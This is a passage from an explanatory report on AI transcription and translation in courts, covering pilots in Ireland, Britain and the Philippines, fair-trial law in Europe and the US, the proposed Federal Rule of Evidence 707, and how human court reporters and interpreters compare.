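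The Irish service also reported a word error rate of 2.2%, after its staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors. These figures do not quite match, since 585 errors in 30,000 words would be just under 2%. Poor sound caused far more problems than regional accents. The reported results do not include how many errors changed the meaning or how often the software named the wrong speaker.

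An error matters less in a search tool, because a judge who finds the right passage can then play the recording. The tool can still cause an omission error. If the software has mistranscribed the word that the judge searches for, the search may miss the passage, and the judge may conclude that the witness never said the word.

### Judges' notes in asylum appeals

Judges in Britain are using AI transcription to produce the notes they use to write their decisions. The Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against Home Office decisions, such as refusals of asylum. Many of its judges used to write or type notes while they listened. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes a government tool that transcribes evidence, arguments and spoken decisions in real time, then turns them into structured case notes, summaries and other hearing documents.

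The unit lists three "pilot signals": less reliance on manual notes, faster production of documents, and more time for judges to engage with the parties and the evidence. It gives no numbers for them, and the list does not include accuracy or the share of errors that judges missed.

Official statements about the pilot's results are positive but vague. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, told MPs that the pilot had been "a great success", according to EIN's *Lady Chief Justice*. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026) that tests in early 2025 had "evidenced strong accuracy", but gave no figure. In March 2026 Sackman said that the ministry had not published an estimate of the time transcription would save across the courts, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts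 and Tribunals Service* (2026).

Sackman promised in January 2026 that any expansion would come with robust processes for identifying, challenging and correcting errors. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a later progress report, says that the tool is now in use across the whole chamber. The report does not describe those processes or give an error rate. The ministry was still preparing the tool's entry in the government's public register of algorithms.

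The chamber has good reasons to want help. At the end of 2025 it had 139,000 open cases, and appeals took 58 weeks on average, according to EIN's *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges*. A judge who doesn't have to write constantly can also watch the witness and ask better questions. Handwritten notes leave out much of what people say, so even an imperfect transcript may be an improvement. According to the government's plan for AI in the justice system, which the Law Society Gazette covered, the software could create transcripts where none exist.

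Asylum appeals are difficult for speech recognition because many people speak through an interpreter or in English that is not their first language. EIN's review reports that interpreters in remote hearings cannot always find a quiet, private place to work. The names of villages and militias are likely to cause further errors.

The outcome can depend on whether the judge believes the appellant, so small errors are dangerous. If a woman testifies that she fled on the thirteenth of the month and the software prints "thirtieth", the notes will contradict her written statement, which gives the thirteenth. A judge who writes the decision a few weeks later, with no clear memory of the date she gave, could treat the false contradiction as a reason to disbelieve her.

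A judge's own notes can contain the same mistake, so a fair test would compare both kinds of notes with recordings of the same hearings. It would also examine the AI summaries separately, because a summary can omit an explanation that the transcript recorded correctly. The government does not appear to have published such a test. Many appellants have no lawyer and speak limited English, so they would struggle to find the error when they receive the written decision.

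### From notes to the Crown Court record

The government is now studying whether the same tool could produce official transcripts for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* (2026), a government press release, says victims have had to pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for a transcript. Cheaper transcripts would also help people considering an appeal.

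Private companies currently produce these transcripts by hand. Their contract requires 99.5% accuracy, and the ministry is aiming for a similar level from AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Law Reporting* (2025). The contract figure does not show how accurate the companies' transcripts actually are.

A transcript for an appeal also needs a clear legal status. An MP asked whether AI transcripts would have the same status as human ones in appeals. In January, three months before the government announced the Crown Court study, Sackman replied that any expansion would have to define this and include human review, according to a Parallel Parliament record also headed *Criminal Proceedings* (2026). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants courts to keep the audio so that people can verify the transcripts, according to Canadian Lawyer's *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to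 trial Justice Transcribe service*. Any procedure for correcting errors would depend largely on that audio.

### The Philippine pilot

The Philippine Supreme Court has released more figures than Britain has. From July 2023 to September 2024, it tested a transcription system called Scriptix in the Sandiganbayan, a court that tries corruption cases, and in 41 lower courts. Newsbytes.PH's *SC cites successful pilot rollout of AI-powered transcription project* reported the results, which Chief Justice Alexander Gesmundo announced at a convention of court stenographers. Courts cut transcription time by an average of 50%, and some by 80%. Accuracy rose from 70% to between 90% and 95% as staff kept using the system. The system also got better at transcribing "Taglish", the mixture of Tagalog and English often spoken in Philippine courtrooms.

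The table applies these percentages to 40,000 words, roughly a five-hour hearing. It treats accuracy as the share of words that are correct, though the reports of the Philippine results do not define the term.

| Transcript | Accuracy | Wrong words in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crown Court, human suppliers | 99.5% required | 200 |
| Irish test | 97.8% | 880 |
| Philippine pilot, best results | 90–95% | 2,000–4,000 |
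| Philippine pilot, early results | 70% | 12,000 |
| British asylum appeals | Not published | Unknown |

The courts recorded different speech and may have counted errors differently, so the table cannot show which software is best. The Philippine system's accuracy also depended on the microphone and background noise, according to a court official in The LaSallian's *Supreme Court eyes AI-assisted applications to optimize legal proceedings* (2025), so some of the improvement may have come from better recording habits rather than the software.

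The Philippine figures seem to describe the software's draft, which a stenographer then corrects. She would have to fix nine out of ten errors to bring a draft from 95% accuracy to the 99.5% that the British contract requires, and 19 out of 20 if the draft started at 90%. The volunteers in the German caption study fixed only about a third of errors, although they had less time and were not professional transcribers.

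Gesmundo did not report how accurate the transcripts were after correction, which is the figure that matters most for an appeal. The time savings do not show that the corrected transcripts were accurate, because a stenographer who stopped checking them against the recording would also finish sooner. The results came from the institution that was about to buy the system, and the reports do not mention an independent evaluation.

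Philippine court administrators told stenographers in June 2025 to use Scriptix, according to *SC eyes AI work on legal documents* (Bautista, 2025). Chief Justice Gesmundo has promised that AI will support stenographers, not replace them. The country has more than 7,000 court stenographers, and court rules require them to give their notes to the clerk immediately after each session, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Chief Justice Gesmundo Hails Court Stenographers as True Frontliners*. If stenographers keep taking full notes during hearings, they can check any line they doubt in the Scriptix draft against what they wrote before seeing the software's wording.

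## What the right to a fair trial requires

Fair-trial law gives defendants broad rights, such as the right to understand the accusation and challenge the evidence. It predates transcription and translation software and sets no maximum error rate for them. A court will usually act on a bad transcript or translation only if the errors interfered with one of the defendant's fair-trial rights.

### Language rights in Europe

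Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, lists the minimum rights of anyone charged with a crime. Under Article 6(3)(a), the authorities must promptly inform the defendant of the accusation, in detail and in a language she understands. Under Article 6(3)(e), a defendant who cannot understand or speak the court's language has the right to a free interpreter.

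The European Court of Human Rights decides whether countries have respected these rights. In *Brozicek v. Italy* (1989), Italian prosecutors sent a German man a notice of the charges in Italian, and he replied that he could not understand it. The Court found a violation because Italy had neither translated the notice nor shown that he knew enough Italian. A machine translation that renders a charge of battery as the word for an electrical battery would arguably fail the same test.

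The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025) explains that the right to an interpreter also covers police questioning and documents, but only as far as the defendant needs to understand them for a fair trial. The help must be good enough for her to know the case against her and give her own version of events. The help need not be in writing, because the Convention provides for an "interpreter", not a "translator". Brannan's *Identifying written translation in criminal proceedings as a separate right* notes that the Court has often accepted an oral translation or explanation of a document.

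The Convention probably does not forbid machine translation as such. The Court has declined to lay down detailed rules on how countries provide interpreters and asks whether the help was effective. It does not appear to have ruled on translation software yet. A correct machine translation of the charges, which the defendant can keep and reread, might serve her better than an interpreter's hurried summary.

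The authorities may have to check interpretation as well as provide it, if they have reason to think that it is inadequate. In *Cuscani v. the United Kingdom* (2002), an Italian man was sentenced for tax offences without an interpreter, although the judge knew that he needed one. His barrister suggested that they "make do and mend" with the help of the man's brother, but nobody asked the brother to translate anything. The Court found a violation and described the trial judge as the ultimate guardian of fairness.

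In *Vizgirda v. Slovenia* (2018), a Lithuanian defendant had a Russian interpreter, but nobody had checked how well he knew Russian. The Court found a violation even though he had not complained during the trial, partly because nobody had told him that he could have an interpreter in his own language. A speaker of an Arabic dialect could be in a similar position if the police used software designed for Modern Standard Arabic.

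Human interpreters can also fail in ways that software does not. Amanda Knox complained that the interpreter at her police interview in Italy had acted as a mediator instead of just translating. In *Knox v. Italy* (2019), the Court found a violation because the Italian courts had never properly examined that complaint.

EU law covers quality in more detail. Article 5 of *Directive 2010/64/EU* (2010) requires countries to take concrete measures to ensure that interpretation and translation are good enough for a fair trial. The directive also entitles defendants to a written translation of essential documents, including the charges, although an oral one can replace it if the proceedings remain fair. *The Directive on Interpretation and Translation in Criminal Proceedings* describes how these rules extend to conversations between defendants and their lawyers. A defence lawyer who relies on a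 phone app to talk to a client may therefore be giving the client less than the directive requires.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Swedish national whom Hungarian police had questioned through an interpreter. The Hungarian judge could not tell whether the interpreter was competent. The EU court held that national courts must be able to review the quality of interpretation, and that a country may not try a person in her absence if nobody can establish whether the interpretation was good enough for her to understand the accusation. By that reasoning, police who explained a charge through an app and saved neither the audio nor the text could have difficulty proving that the suspect understood it.

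These rights have been weaker in practice. Article 7 of the directive requires the authorities to record that an interpreter took part, but not what the interpreter said. *Directive 2010/64/EU on translation and interpretation services in criminal proceedings*, a study of Germany, Poland and Spain, finds the directive's implementation disheartening and reports fears that standards are now lower than before. The EU AI Act, covered in a later section, adds requirements for some of the software.

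### Language rights and the record in the United States

Although the US Constitution does not mention interpreters, American courts have derived a right to an interpreter from its general guarantee of due process and from the defendant's rights to be present at trial and confront witnesses.

The leading case is *United States ex rel. Negron v. New York* (1970). Rogelio Negron, who spoke no English, had been convicted of murder. His lawyer spoke no Spanish, and 12 of the 14 prosecution witnesses testified in English. An interpreter who worked for the prosecution gave Negron short summaries of their testimony during breaks. A federal appeals court ruled that the trial was unfair, because a defendant who cannot follow the testimony cannot help his lawyer challenge it. Negron had never asked for a better interpreter, but the court did not hold this against him. It said that a judge who knows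 a defendant has severe difficulty with the language must tell him he can have an interpreter.

A defendant who followed her trial through live machine translation would understand far more of the testimony than Negron did. But if the software reversed the meaning of a witness's answer, she might raise the wrong objection with her lawyer or fail to raise one.

The Court Interpreters Act of 1978 requires federal judges to use a certified or otherwise qualified interpreter if a defendant's language difficulties would stop her from following the case or communicating with her lawyer or the judge. It applies only to cases that the federal government brings, so most American defendants depend on state law. The Act also allows a judge to order a sound recording of an interpreted hearing, which is useful because the official transcript normally contains only the English. If a witness says "sí" and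 the interpreter says "no", the transcript shows only "no", but a recording would include the original answer.

Defendants also need a record good enough for an appeal. In *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state cannot deny poor defendants an adequate appeal because they cannot pay for a transcript. Later decisions allow a cheaper substitute if it is complete enough for the issues the defendant wants to raise. A court might therefore offer a free machine transcript instead. That could be enough for an appeal about the length of a prison sentence, but not for one that depends on a witness's exact words.

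### When the text becomes the evidence

In a trial involving a recorded conversation, the recording is normally the evidence and the transcript only helps jurors follow it. The judge in the Australian murder trial told jurors this, but Fraser's experiments suggest that the instruction does little to undo the transcript's priming effect. Jurors who hear something different from the transcript are still free to rely on what they hear.

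American courts generally treat the English translation itself as the evidence, because English-speaking jurors would learn almost nothing from a recording in, say, Tigrinya. Judges often tell jurors who know the original language to accept the translation anyway, so that everyone decides the case on the same evidence. That reason is sensible, but it means a juror who notices that the translation left out a "not" must ignore the error.

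The side that offers a transcript or translation must first authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim. For a transcript, a witness usually testifies that they compared it with the recording. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows computer output to be authenticated with evidence that the system produces an accurate result.

The standard for authentication is low, since the judge only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that proving authenticity is much easier than proving reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that the rule's wording confuses the two. A certificate that a transcript came from a particular program might authenticate it without showing that the program could accurately transcribe speech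 in the suspect's accent.

### Whose words are they?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers to prove its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. But prosecutors can use a defendant's own statements against her. If a suspect tells an officer in English, "I took the bag," the officer can repeat this in court.

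When a defendant speaks to a police officer through an interpreter, the officer knows only what the interpreter said. Most American courts deal with this by treating the interpreter as a "language conduit", so that the interpreter's words count as the defendant's own. In the leading case, *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), as summarised in Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, the court treated the defendant and the interpreter as the same person, so the defendant could not complain of having no chance to confront the interpreter.

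The court in *Nazemian* considered who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how skilled the interpreter was, and whether later events were consistent with the translation. Xu (2014) explains in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* that federal courts designed the theory for hearsay, then extended it to the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them.

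The Minnesota Supreme Court applied the theory in *State v. Lopez-Ramos* (2019), a case that *Criminal Law Incompatible Approaches to Interpreters* (2021) examines. Police had questioned Lopez-Ramos through an interpreter in Spanish, his second language. The prosecution never verified the interpreter's identity or location, mainly because Lopez-Ramos had not formally challenged the translation. The court found no violation of his right to confront witnesses.

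The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit took a different view in *United States v. Charles* (2013), which Ross (2014) discusses in *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements*. The court held that the interpreter's English words were the interpreter's own statement, so the defendant had a right to question the interpreter. The defendant still lost her appeal because her lawyer had not objected at trial and the law had not been clear enough for the mistake to count as obvious.

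In *The Hearsay and Confrontation Clause Problems*, Bolitho argues that the conduit theory rests on a false idea of what interpreters do. Interpreters have to choose between possible meanings, as the disagreement over "¿Cómo?" in the Kansas traffic case shows. A defendant who cannot question the interpreter cannot ask about those choices.

### Whether software can be a mouthpiece

When software does the interpreting, the interpreter's skill is the most important of the four points, because the main concern with software is accuracy. Software has no motive to help the police and no opinion about the suspect, so it might seem to fit the conduit theory better than a person does in those respects. To show that it is accurate enough, the prosecution would need test results for the same language and a similar kind of speech, in place of the certificate a human interpreter can have.

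The NCSC's *Machine Translation Guide* advises American state courts to evaluate their use of machine translation regularly. Such evaluations could provide some of this evidence, but a trooper with a phone app is unlikely to have any. Later events do not help much either, since Carmenates opened his bag without having validly consented.

Some courts treat the interpreter as the defendant's agent. This theory fits software badly because the relevant rules refer to a person the defendant authorised to speak, or to an agent or employee, and an app the police chose is none of these.

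The prosecution may not need either theory. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says or writes, and several courts have held that a machine's automatic output is not hearsay. In 2015, for example, a federal appeals court accepted a marker and coordinates that Google Earth had automatically placed on a map. If courts treated translation software the same way, its English output would not be hearsay, and there would be no witness to confront. Defendants in the Eleventh Circuit would then lose their right to question the interpreter if an app replaced that person, even if the app was less accurate.

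Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes to close this gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), this would let courts sort AI evidence with the rules they already use for people's statements, without excluding all of it. But judges could still treat translation software as a mere conduit and admit the translated text.

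### How to challenge a machine

A defendant cannot cross-examine software but can challenge its output in other ways. A draft note by the committee Furman chairs mentions expert testimony, reports and data about the system, and proof that its outputs have been inconsistent. A defendant could ask a qualified interpreter to translate the recording again, or show that the same software produces a different result when run a second time. She could also point out the software's obvious mistakes elsewhere in the same interview.

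All of these except the last require the original words or access to the software. Cruz-Zamora's lawyers could not retranslate the trooper's exact question because nobody had saved what the trooper typed. The same version of the software may also be hard to get, since suppliers update their products and a trial can take place years after an interview.

Article 6(3)(d) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to examine witnesses against them. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied it to some documents, including an arresting officer's report. If a conviction depends mainly on a witness whom the defendant could not question, the Court looks for strong safeguards to compensate. For machine-translated evidence, these might include a saved recording and an independent translation. But the Court developed this test for absent witnesses, so it is uncertain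 how far it would apply to software.

### Rule 707

Federal judges must check that an expert's methods are reliable before the jury hears the expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply a similar test to AI output that a party presents without an expert. Under the latest draft, the party would still normally need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result.

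The draft note would have judges ask whether the system's training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions. These are good questions for speech recognition. An accuracy figure from studio recordings, for example, would not show that a system could transcribe a Punjabi English speaker recorded on a body-worn camera.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided to study it further, and the committee above it agreed in June, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that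 any version was more than three years from taking effect.

Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October meeting struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

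Even if the rule took effect, it would cover only those tools in police stations and courts whose output would count as expert evidence if a person gave it. Translating a foreign-language recording usually counts, so the rule would probably cover machine-translated phone messages that prosecutors offered without a human translator.

Transcription is a harder case, because a police officer can often testify about what is on a recording without being an expert. If an officer checks an AI draft against the recording and adopts it, prosecutors might present it as the officer's own transcript. A transcript that jurors use only as an aid is not evidence.

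At the May meeting, the federal defender Nicole Owens distinguished between an exact copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, and software that draws conclusions from those contents. Automatic transcription software infers every word, but the transcript looks like an exact copy of what someone said. A judge who did not know that the words were inferred could easily treat the transcript as an exact copy.

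The rule is also limited to evidence presented at trial. A judge who decides before trial whether a driver consented to a search is not bound by most evidence rules, so Rule 707 would not have applied to the Google Translate cases. It would not cover the official court transcript or a judge's AI notes either, because no party offers them as evidence.

### From a wrong word to a new trial

Suppose a suspect says in Spanish that she did not see the victim that night, and the English translation says that she did. To get a remedy, she would normally have to get through four steps:

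1. Someone notices that the English is wrong.
2. Her lawyer objects in time, ideally before the jury reads the translation.
3. She proves what she really said, usually with the recording and a qualified interpreter.
4. If she raises the error only on appeal, the judges decide whether it mattered enough to overturn the conviction.

The fourth step is much harder if her lawyer missed the second. American federal courts use different tests depending on the type of error and whether the lawyer objected.

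| Situation | What each side must show |
|---|---|
| Breach of a constitutional right, with an objection | The prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict |
| Other error, with an objection | The prosecution must show that the error did not substantially influence the verdict |
| No objection | The defendant must show an obvious error, a reasonable probability of a different result, and serious harm to the fairness or reputation of the proceedings |

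The prosecution might struggle to prove that the suspect's apparent admission made no difference, even if two other witnesses also placed her with the victim. If the defence had not objected, she would have to show that the jury might well have acquitted her had it read the correct translation. An appeal court in England and Wales instead asks whether the conviction is "unsafe".

Courts have a good reason to require an objection. In *Valladares v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court said that a judge can correct problems with an interpreter only if someone mentions them. Without this requirement, a defendant could stay silent, wait for the verdict and complain only if she lost. But this reasoning applies only if she knows about the problem, and a defendant who hears a fluent mistranslation usually does not.

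Errors in the official record raise a similar difficulty. If the two sides disagree about what happened at a federal trial, the trial judge settles the dispute and can correct the record. When a substantial part of a transcript is missing and a new lawyer handles the appeal, some federal courts order a new trial without proof of specific harm, while others require such proof. These rules work best for obvious gaps or errors, such as the wrong speaker names in *Williams*, and less well for a single wrong word, because the transcript still looks complete.

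A defendant who does not know the court's language is in the worst position, because she knows what she said but cannot read the English translation, while her lawyer can read the translation but may not know what she said. An interpreter could read the translation back to her, but only if someone thinks to ask. In federal cases, a court-appointed lawyer can request money for an independent translator but has to explain why one is necessary, which is hard to do when the existing translation reads well.

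A defendant could later argue that her lawyer was incompetent for not checking the translation. In an American court, she would first have to find the error, then show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that there was a reasonable probability of a different result without the lawyer's mistake.

Strasbourg law is somewhat more forgiving, as *Vizgirda* shows, because national courts must check for language difficulties themselves. But a judge is more likely to notice that a defendant has the wrong interpreter than that a translation that reads well contains a wrong word. If nobody notices the error, nobody can raise it in a complaint or an appeal.

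### Whether existing law is enough

The US Department of Justice thinks existing evidence rules are adequate. It argued that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Its representative told the committee that the problem of AI evidence without an expert was still hypothetical, and that judges could already require experts when they needed them. Bellin also thinks the American rules mostly work, except that they leave a gap when ordinary witnesses repeat AI output.

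Some of the cases support this view because the courts did not need a special rule for AI. The Kansas court excluded the drugs under ordinary consent rules, and the Michigan judge corrected an AI transcript by playing the recording.

Owens told the committee that federal defenders were already seeing AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that a judge can currently admit a program's conclusion through a witness who knows nothing about how the program works. But not all defence lawyers want Rule 707. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) warned that the original draft could make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert.

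Bloomberg Law suggested that courts may learn during the delay whether the problem is big enough to need a new rule. This is a poor test for transcripts and translations, because courts will hear only about errors that somebody noticed.

The existing rights are broad enough to cover a serious mistranslation or a false confession in a transcript. Their main weakness is that the defendant has to discover the error. A duty to disclose that software produced a text, and to hand over the original recording or messages, would probably help more defendants than Rule 707, because their lawyers would at least know to check the text and be able to do so.

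## How human transcribers and interpreters compare

A lawyer who obtains the original recording still needs someone to transcribe or translate it accurately. The strongest argument for the software is that a human transcriber or translator may make serious mistakes, take months to find or be unavailable. A fair comparison is therefore between the software and the people who would actually do the work, none of whom produces a perfect transcript either.

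### Court reporters and African American English

American court reporters must reach 95% or 98% accuracy to qualify, depending on the certifying organisation, but the tests do not cover nonstandard dialects. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, a third of the official pool, on African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules.

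Jones and Kalbfeld describe the method in a blog post with the same title. Nine native speakers read sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by 10 seconds of silence. They wrote down the words and paraphrased the sentence in "classroom English". The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

On average, the court reporters got 59.5% of whole sentences and 82.9% of words right. That is 171 errors in 1,000 words, more than three times what a 95% standard allows. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, when or where. The reporters paraphrased only 33% of the sentences correctly, and some transcribed every word of a sentence but still misunderstood it. Neither the reporters' race nor their years in the job made a significant difference to accuracy.

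| What the speaker said | What a court reporter wrote |
|---|---|
| He don't be in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood |
| He a delivery man | He's Larry, man |
| He don't eat meat | He's bindling me |

The first sentence means that a man is not usually in the area. The transcript drops the negative and changes "he" to "we", so the speaker appears to be planning to go there.

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA, 2019) objected that the study did not use live testimony, during which a reporter can interrupt, look at the live display of the transcript or suggest a qualified interpreter. The criticism is fair, and the error rate in a real trial may well be lower. But a reporter will interrupt only if she realises that she has misunderstood, and she may not notice a mishearing that makes sense, such as "He's Larry, man". Jones and Kalbfeld also say that courts officially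 encourage reporters to ask questions but strongly discourage it in practice. The researchers oppose using interpreters for speakers of the dialect and want certification tests to include the dialect instead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

### An interpreter's 200 errors

In the Australian state of Victoria, a woman testified in Arabic against her former husband, who faced 12 charges, including seven of aggravated servitude over the alleged exploitation of her and their six children. The court recorded her testimony for a future jury. The defence then hired a second accredited interpreter, who found more than 200 errors in the first one's work, according to *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors* (Robbie, 2026). The first interpreter said that the husband grabbed a metal bar and hit one of the children with it, but the woman had said that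 he hit the television.

The defence argued that about 100 of the errors were prejudicial and that the court should exclude all of her evidence. Justice John Champion refused, ruling that each error needed separate consideration. The jury would instead receive an amended transcript that restored what the interpreter had left out, marked what he or she had added so that jurors could disregard it, and replaced wrong passages with an agreed version.

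This remedy depended on the defence having a record of the Arabic and a second interpreter to review it, and many defendants have neither. *Translated Transcripts From Covert Recordings Used for Evidence in Court* examined English translations of Vietnamese conversations that prosecutors had used in Victorian drug trials. The human translators had made frequent, significant errors, but only an expert fluent in both languages could easily detect them, so the trials tended to go ahead without anyone adequately testing the translations. A lawyer who doesn't understand Vietnamese is no more likely to notice a fluent mistranslation by a person than one by a machine.

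### Police staff as transcribers

In England and Wales, police employees may transcribe body-worn camera, phone and doorbell recordings as well as interviews. Harrington knows of no national guidance for this work. Some employees do it well, but one transcript turned a conversation about lifting weights at the gym into talk of drug weights, and mistakes like this are not uncommon. Some police transcripts leave out a lot of information, and others supply words where there is no speech, much as Whisper does. Transcripts may also summarise where the reader expects the exact words, or fail to show who is speaking.

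Forensic speech experts are more careful. They usually start without any information about the case, write several drafts and involve at least two people. Transcribing indistinct audio can take them 60 to 100 times the length of the recording, so a ten-minute covert recording could take 10 to 17 hours. The process usually takes weeks or months, so few cases can get this treatment. Even these safeguards are voluntary, because the regulator does not require the experts to prove that their methods work.

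When a police interview is in English and the recording is clear, a court can often use the recording instead of a human or machine transcript. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, told the House of Lords Public Services Committee that the code governing police interviews does not require a transcript. She thinks courts could avoid much of the risk by using the recording. That would not always work. One committee member recalled sitting on a Manchester jury that could not hear a child's video evidence and had to read it instead. The case for software is stronger where the court needs a translation, because a recording in Vietnamese, for example, would not help English-speaking jurors.

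### When no interpreter is available

Courts in England and Wales book interpreters about 17,000 times a month, in more than 150 possible languages. They make 27% of these bookings only a day before the hearing, according to the Hansard debate *Interpreting Services in the Courts* (2025). A lack of interpreters led to over 600 trial postponements in the first nine months of 2024.

The House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Lost in translation?* (2025) concluded that the current state of the interpreting service presented "a significant risk to the administration of justice", according to a summary in *Lost in translation* by CIOL, a professional body for linguists. Official figures showed complaints in only 1% of cases with an interpreter, but the committee thought the complaints process hid many problems.

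The government disagreed. *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report* (Sackman, 2025) cited a 96% success rate and said there were no recorded miscarriages of justice caused by poor interpreting. Missing interpreters accounted for 0.7% of delayed trials in 2024, although the covering letter gives the figure as a share of all trials. *Six-month update on interpreting services in the courts* (Sackman, 2025) reported that the success rate had risen to 97% by early 2025.

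The success rate mainly shows whether courts got the interpreters they booked, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. The ministry pays assessors to observe a sample of bookings and informs the judge if they find a problem. But the committee pointed out that they cannot assess whispered interpreting, which defendants often rely on to follow what others say in court. In the Lords debate, Lord Blencathra asked who would know if an interpreter was getting it wrong. The absence of recorded miscarriages of justice is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as it is for software.

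American courts are also short of interpreters. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 working full time (Austin, 2026, *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*). In northern California, 42% of interpreters have left the job in nine years, according to union figures (KTVU, *Court interpreters set to walk off the job*). San Francisco's interpreters planned a walkout in October 2026 over low pay and complained about weak remote interpreting (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’*). A certified interpreter in Washington State said that too few people were joining the profession to replace those retiring (HeraldNet, 2026, *SnoCo Council recognizes interpreters role in providing justice*).

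Davis Vanguard's *Court Watch* (2026) describes a California case, already nearly six years old, in which the court could not find an interpreter for Malayalam, a language of southern India. The judge asked an interpreter who was there for another case, and who spoke Hindi, Punjabi and Urdu, to check whether the defendant understood her, but he did not. The judge postponed the case for two weeks, although the prosecutor said that the victim wanted it resolved and that the defendant had previously testified in English.

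Delay can hurt victims as much as defendants. In Cape Town, a case against three police officers accused of torturing a barber was provisionally withdrawn for lack of a Kirundi interpreter. After the case resumed, the new interpreter did not appear. The barber had to save up for each trip to court from another province, according to GroundUp's *South Africa*.

Software is not an obvious solution to these shortages, because it also tends to be worse at languages with little training text. The shortages also result partly from how courts treat interpreters. In England and Wales, the committee's chair told the Lords that the outsourced service had not raised interpreters' pay since 2016. Better pay would not immediately produce a Kirundi interpreter, but a court that buys software because of a shortage should also say what it has done to recruit people.

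### The same speech, transcribed by both

The Philadelphia reporters' error rate of about 17% of words is not directly comparable with Qwen3-ASR's 8.5% for Black speakers in the tests described earlier. The Black speakers in those tests read the same sentences as everyone else, whereas the Philadelphia sentences used the grammar of African American English. Koenecke told Law360 in 2022 that speech recognition might mishandle the dialect's double negatives. The scoring can differ too. If the reference transcript has "gonna" and a reporter writes "going to", a strict count treats this as an error even though the meaning is the same.

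Comparing people with software is more informative when both transcribe the same kinds of speech. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, did this with private transcription services of the kind American courts and lawyers use. Both the human and the AI transcripts contained more mistakes for Black English than for Standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally relevant ways. Switching from people to software would not remove this disparity. A court choosing between them would still need to know which made fewer serious errors on each dialect.

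For police footage, the body-worn camera study described earlier found automatic transcripts noticeably worse than human-edited ones at showing who was speaking. Rev, which sells both AI and human transcription, reaches a similar conclusion in *Speech-to-Text Accuracy*. It recommends AI for searching and first review, but people for transcripts that a lawyer will submit in court. It advertises accuracy above 96% for AI and above 99% for human transcription. Rev has no obvious reason to understate what its AI can do, though these are its own figures.

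No published study appears to have compared software with a human interpreter on the same courtroom testimony. Researchers could do this with the Victorian case by running the witness's original Arabic through translation software and asking independent interpreters to mark both versions without knowing which was which. They would have to use all of the testimony, because testing only the passages the first interpreter got wrong would make the software look better than it is.

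### Doubt, questions and responsibility

Even if a person and a program made the same number of errors, the person could take steps to limit the damage. An interpreter who hears an ambiguous answer can ask the witness what she meant. In an Irish trial over the sexual abuse of a profoundly deaf woman, interpreters used visual timelines to help her explain when things had happened. She had learned sign language late and often answered with a single sign, which would have given software that translates each answer as it comes very little information. The Irish Times' *'New territory'* (2026) reports that two more teams of interpreters watched from the courtroom and alerted the judge to any mistakes.

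A person who cannot make out a word can write "inaudible", whereas speech recognition may fill the gap with a plausible guess. Digital court reporting can also leave gaps, which make the record poor but are visible to the reader. Law360 obtained a 285-page transcript of a 2019 hearing in Maryland with 108 "inaudibles", where the recording system could not make out the words.

If the parties dispute a translation, an interpreter can explain under cross-examination why she chose a word. A court can also stop hiring her, but this protects later defendants only if someone acts. In 2021 Ireland's Court of Appeal set aside a couple's convictions for female genital mutilation after finding serious inaccuracies in the interpreting at their trial. The interpreter continued to work on criminal cases until December 2023 and assisted in more than 240 other cases, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

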